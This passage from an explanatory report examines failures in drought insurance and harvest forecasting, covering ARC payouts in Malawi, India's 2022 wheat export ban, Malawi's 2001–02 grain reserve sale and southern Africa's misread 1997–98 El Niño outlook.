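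Malawi later returned to the scheme with a better-designed policy. An earlier drought contract, supported by the World Bank and the UK, never paid out in four years because it used a national average, in which good rain in one region always offset drought in another. By 2022 the country had four regional policies. African Risk Capacity (ARC) reported that its model estimated about 6.4 million people were at risk that season, the second-highest figure since 2001. The Royal Gazette's *Malawi benefits from payout for African risks* (2022) quoted ARC's insurance chief as expecting a payout of over $14.2 million in June.

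The 2024 payout of $11.2 million came in early August, two months before the lean season, whereas the 2016 payout arrived in the middle of one. The 2024 payout was still small, at about $2 for each of the 5.7 million people whom the IPC expected to be in Phase 3 or worse.

Basis risk still delays payouts elsewhere. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, examined 16 drought payouts from 2020 to 2023. The median payment came 116 days after the end of the season, or 68 days excluding countries where the model had disagreed with losses on the ground. ARC's target is 30 days from the trigger. The evaluators asked for a standard, faster procedure for such disagreements and an outside review of the drought model, neither of which ARC had eight years after the Malawi dispute.

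Paying earlier in the season does not remove basis risk either. In Malawi and Zambia, ARC has piloted a second kind of policy, which pays on early signs of drought. It paid nothing in its first year, 2023–24, according to Poole, Anand and colleagues (2024) in *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*. The worst dry spell that season came only in February. In 2024–25 the policy paid Malawi $311,000, according to the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*.

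### India's wheat exports, 2022

On 16 February 2022, India's agriculture ministry forecast a record wheat harvest of 111.3 million tonnes. The crop had not yet filled its grain, so the forecast depended on normal weather in March. Eight days later Russia invaded Ukraine, and world wheat prices jumped. India had exported about 7 million tonnes in the year to March, and its government set a target of 10 million tonnes for the following year.

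March was India's hottest since records began in 1901. Heat gives wheat less time to fill its grain, which leaves the grains small and light. On 4 May the food ministry lowered the wheat harvest estimate to 105 million tonnes. The commerce ministry nevertheless announced on 12 May that it would send trade delegations to nine countries to promote wheat exports. The next day the government banned exports, except for shipments with letters of credit already in place and sales to governments that asked for help with food security.

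The ministry's final figure for the harvest was 107.7 million tonnes, about 3 percent below the February forecast. Many traders thought the crop was much smaller, and its size is still disputed. Even on the official figures, the shortfall of 3.6 million tonnes was more than a third of the export target. Public stocks were hit harder than the harvest. The government bought about 19 million tonnes from farmers, down from 43 million a year earlier, partly because private traders offered more than the official price. The forecast error alone therefore does not explain the ban, since high world prices would have depleted public stocks even after a better harvest.

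Climate change contributed more here than in Malawi. World Weather Attribution estimated that human-caused warming had made the heat in India and Pakistan about 30 times more likely. Forecasters could not have known about the heat in February, but the officials who promoted exports in May did, and that part of the failure was political. In 2023 the government set up a panel to monitor the effect of heat on wheat and encouraged farmers to sow heat-tolerant varieties. The export ban stayed in force through the next two harvests.

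### Malawi's grain reserve, 2001–02

Malawi's maize harvest fell from about 2.5 million tonnes in 2000 to about 1.7 million in 2001, after floods and erratic rain. Official estimates still suggested that the country would have enough food, because they included large crops of cassava and sweet potatoes to make up for the shortfall. Those crops are hard to measure, since farmers leave them in the ground until they need them, and the estimates were far too high.

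Meanwhile the government was selling its strategic grain reserve, which fell from roughly 165,000 tonnes in 2000 to almost nothing by the second half of 2001. There are two accounts of why it sold the grain, and in neither had anyone advised it to empty the reserve. Reeves attributes the sale to pressure from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF said that consultants for the European Commission had recommended a smaller reserve, of 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes, and that the food agency needed to repay the commercial loan it had taken out to buy the grain.

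Maize prices rose several-fold over the following months, and replacement imports were slow to arrive. The president declared a disaster in February 2002, when people were already dying. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand.

Weather caused the poor harvest, but there is little sign that a changing climate misled the forecasters. The main technical fault was poor data on root crops. The political decisions did more harm, because a reserve is meant to cover errors in harvest estimates. Malawi's Anti-Corruption Bureau later investigated who had bought the grain. Governments and aid agencies in the region also set up vulnerability assessment committees, which measure households' access to food as well as harvests. Malawi's committee produced the figure of 6.5 million that contradicted ARC's model in 2016. The reserve was still a weak point in June 2016,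 when the government reported that it was "virtually exhausted".

### The drought that southern Africa expected, 1997–98

By mid-1997 a very strong El Niño was under way. People in southern Africa remembered the El Niño drought of 1991–92, which had destroyed much of the region's maize. In September 1997, forecasters met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, for the first regional climate outlook forum. They forecast that rainfall over much of the region would probably be normal to below normal in the second half of the season. Newspapers and officials often simplified this to a warning of drought.

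Banks in Zimbabwe cut their lending to farmers, and many farmers bought less seed and fertiliser or planted less maize. Rainfall that season was close to normal over much of the region, though unevenly spread. Zimbabwe's maize harvest still fell by about a third, from 2.2 to 1.4 million tonnes.

The forecast cannot explain the whole fall. In November 1997 the Zimbabwean government listed about 1,500 commercial farms for compulsory purchase, and the currency crashed in the same month. Either event would have made banks more cautious. Uneven rain also reduced yields in some areas. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is unknown how much of the fall the forecast caused.

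It is also unclear whether the forecast was wrong. When an outlook favours dry conditions but leaves a large chance of normal rain, normal rain should follow in many cases. The mistake was treating a probability as a certainty. A bank using a cost-loss rule would have needed to know how likely drought was and how much it stood to lose on a normal season's loans, but in 1997 most lenders had only the word "drought" to go on.

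The forecast relied on the usual link between El Niño and dry weather, but that season the air over southern Africa did not circulate in its usual pattern. There were too few strong El Niños on record for forecasters to know how often that would happen. There is no good evidence that long-term climate change was responsible.

The regional forum has met every year since and publishes its outlooks as probabilities. Forecasters and aid agencies also put more effort into explaining those probabilities to farmers. Evaluators who compare forecast rain with actual rain can easily miss the harm done in 1997–98, because it came from fields that farmers never planted. To measure it, they need records of credit, seed sales and planted area as well as rainfall.
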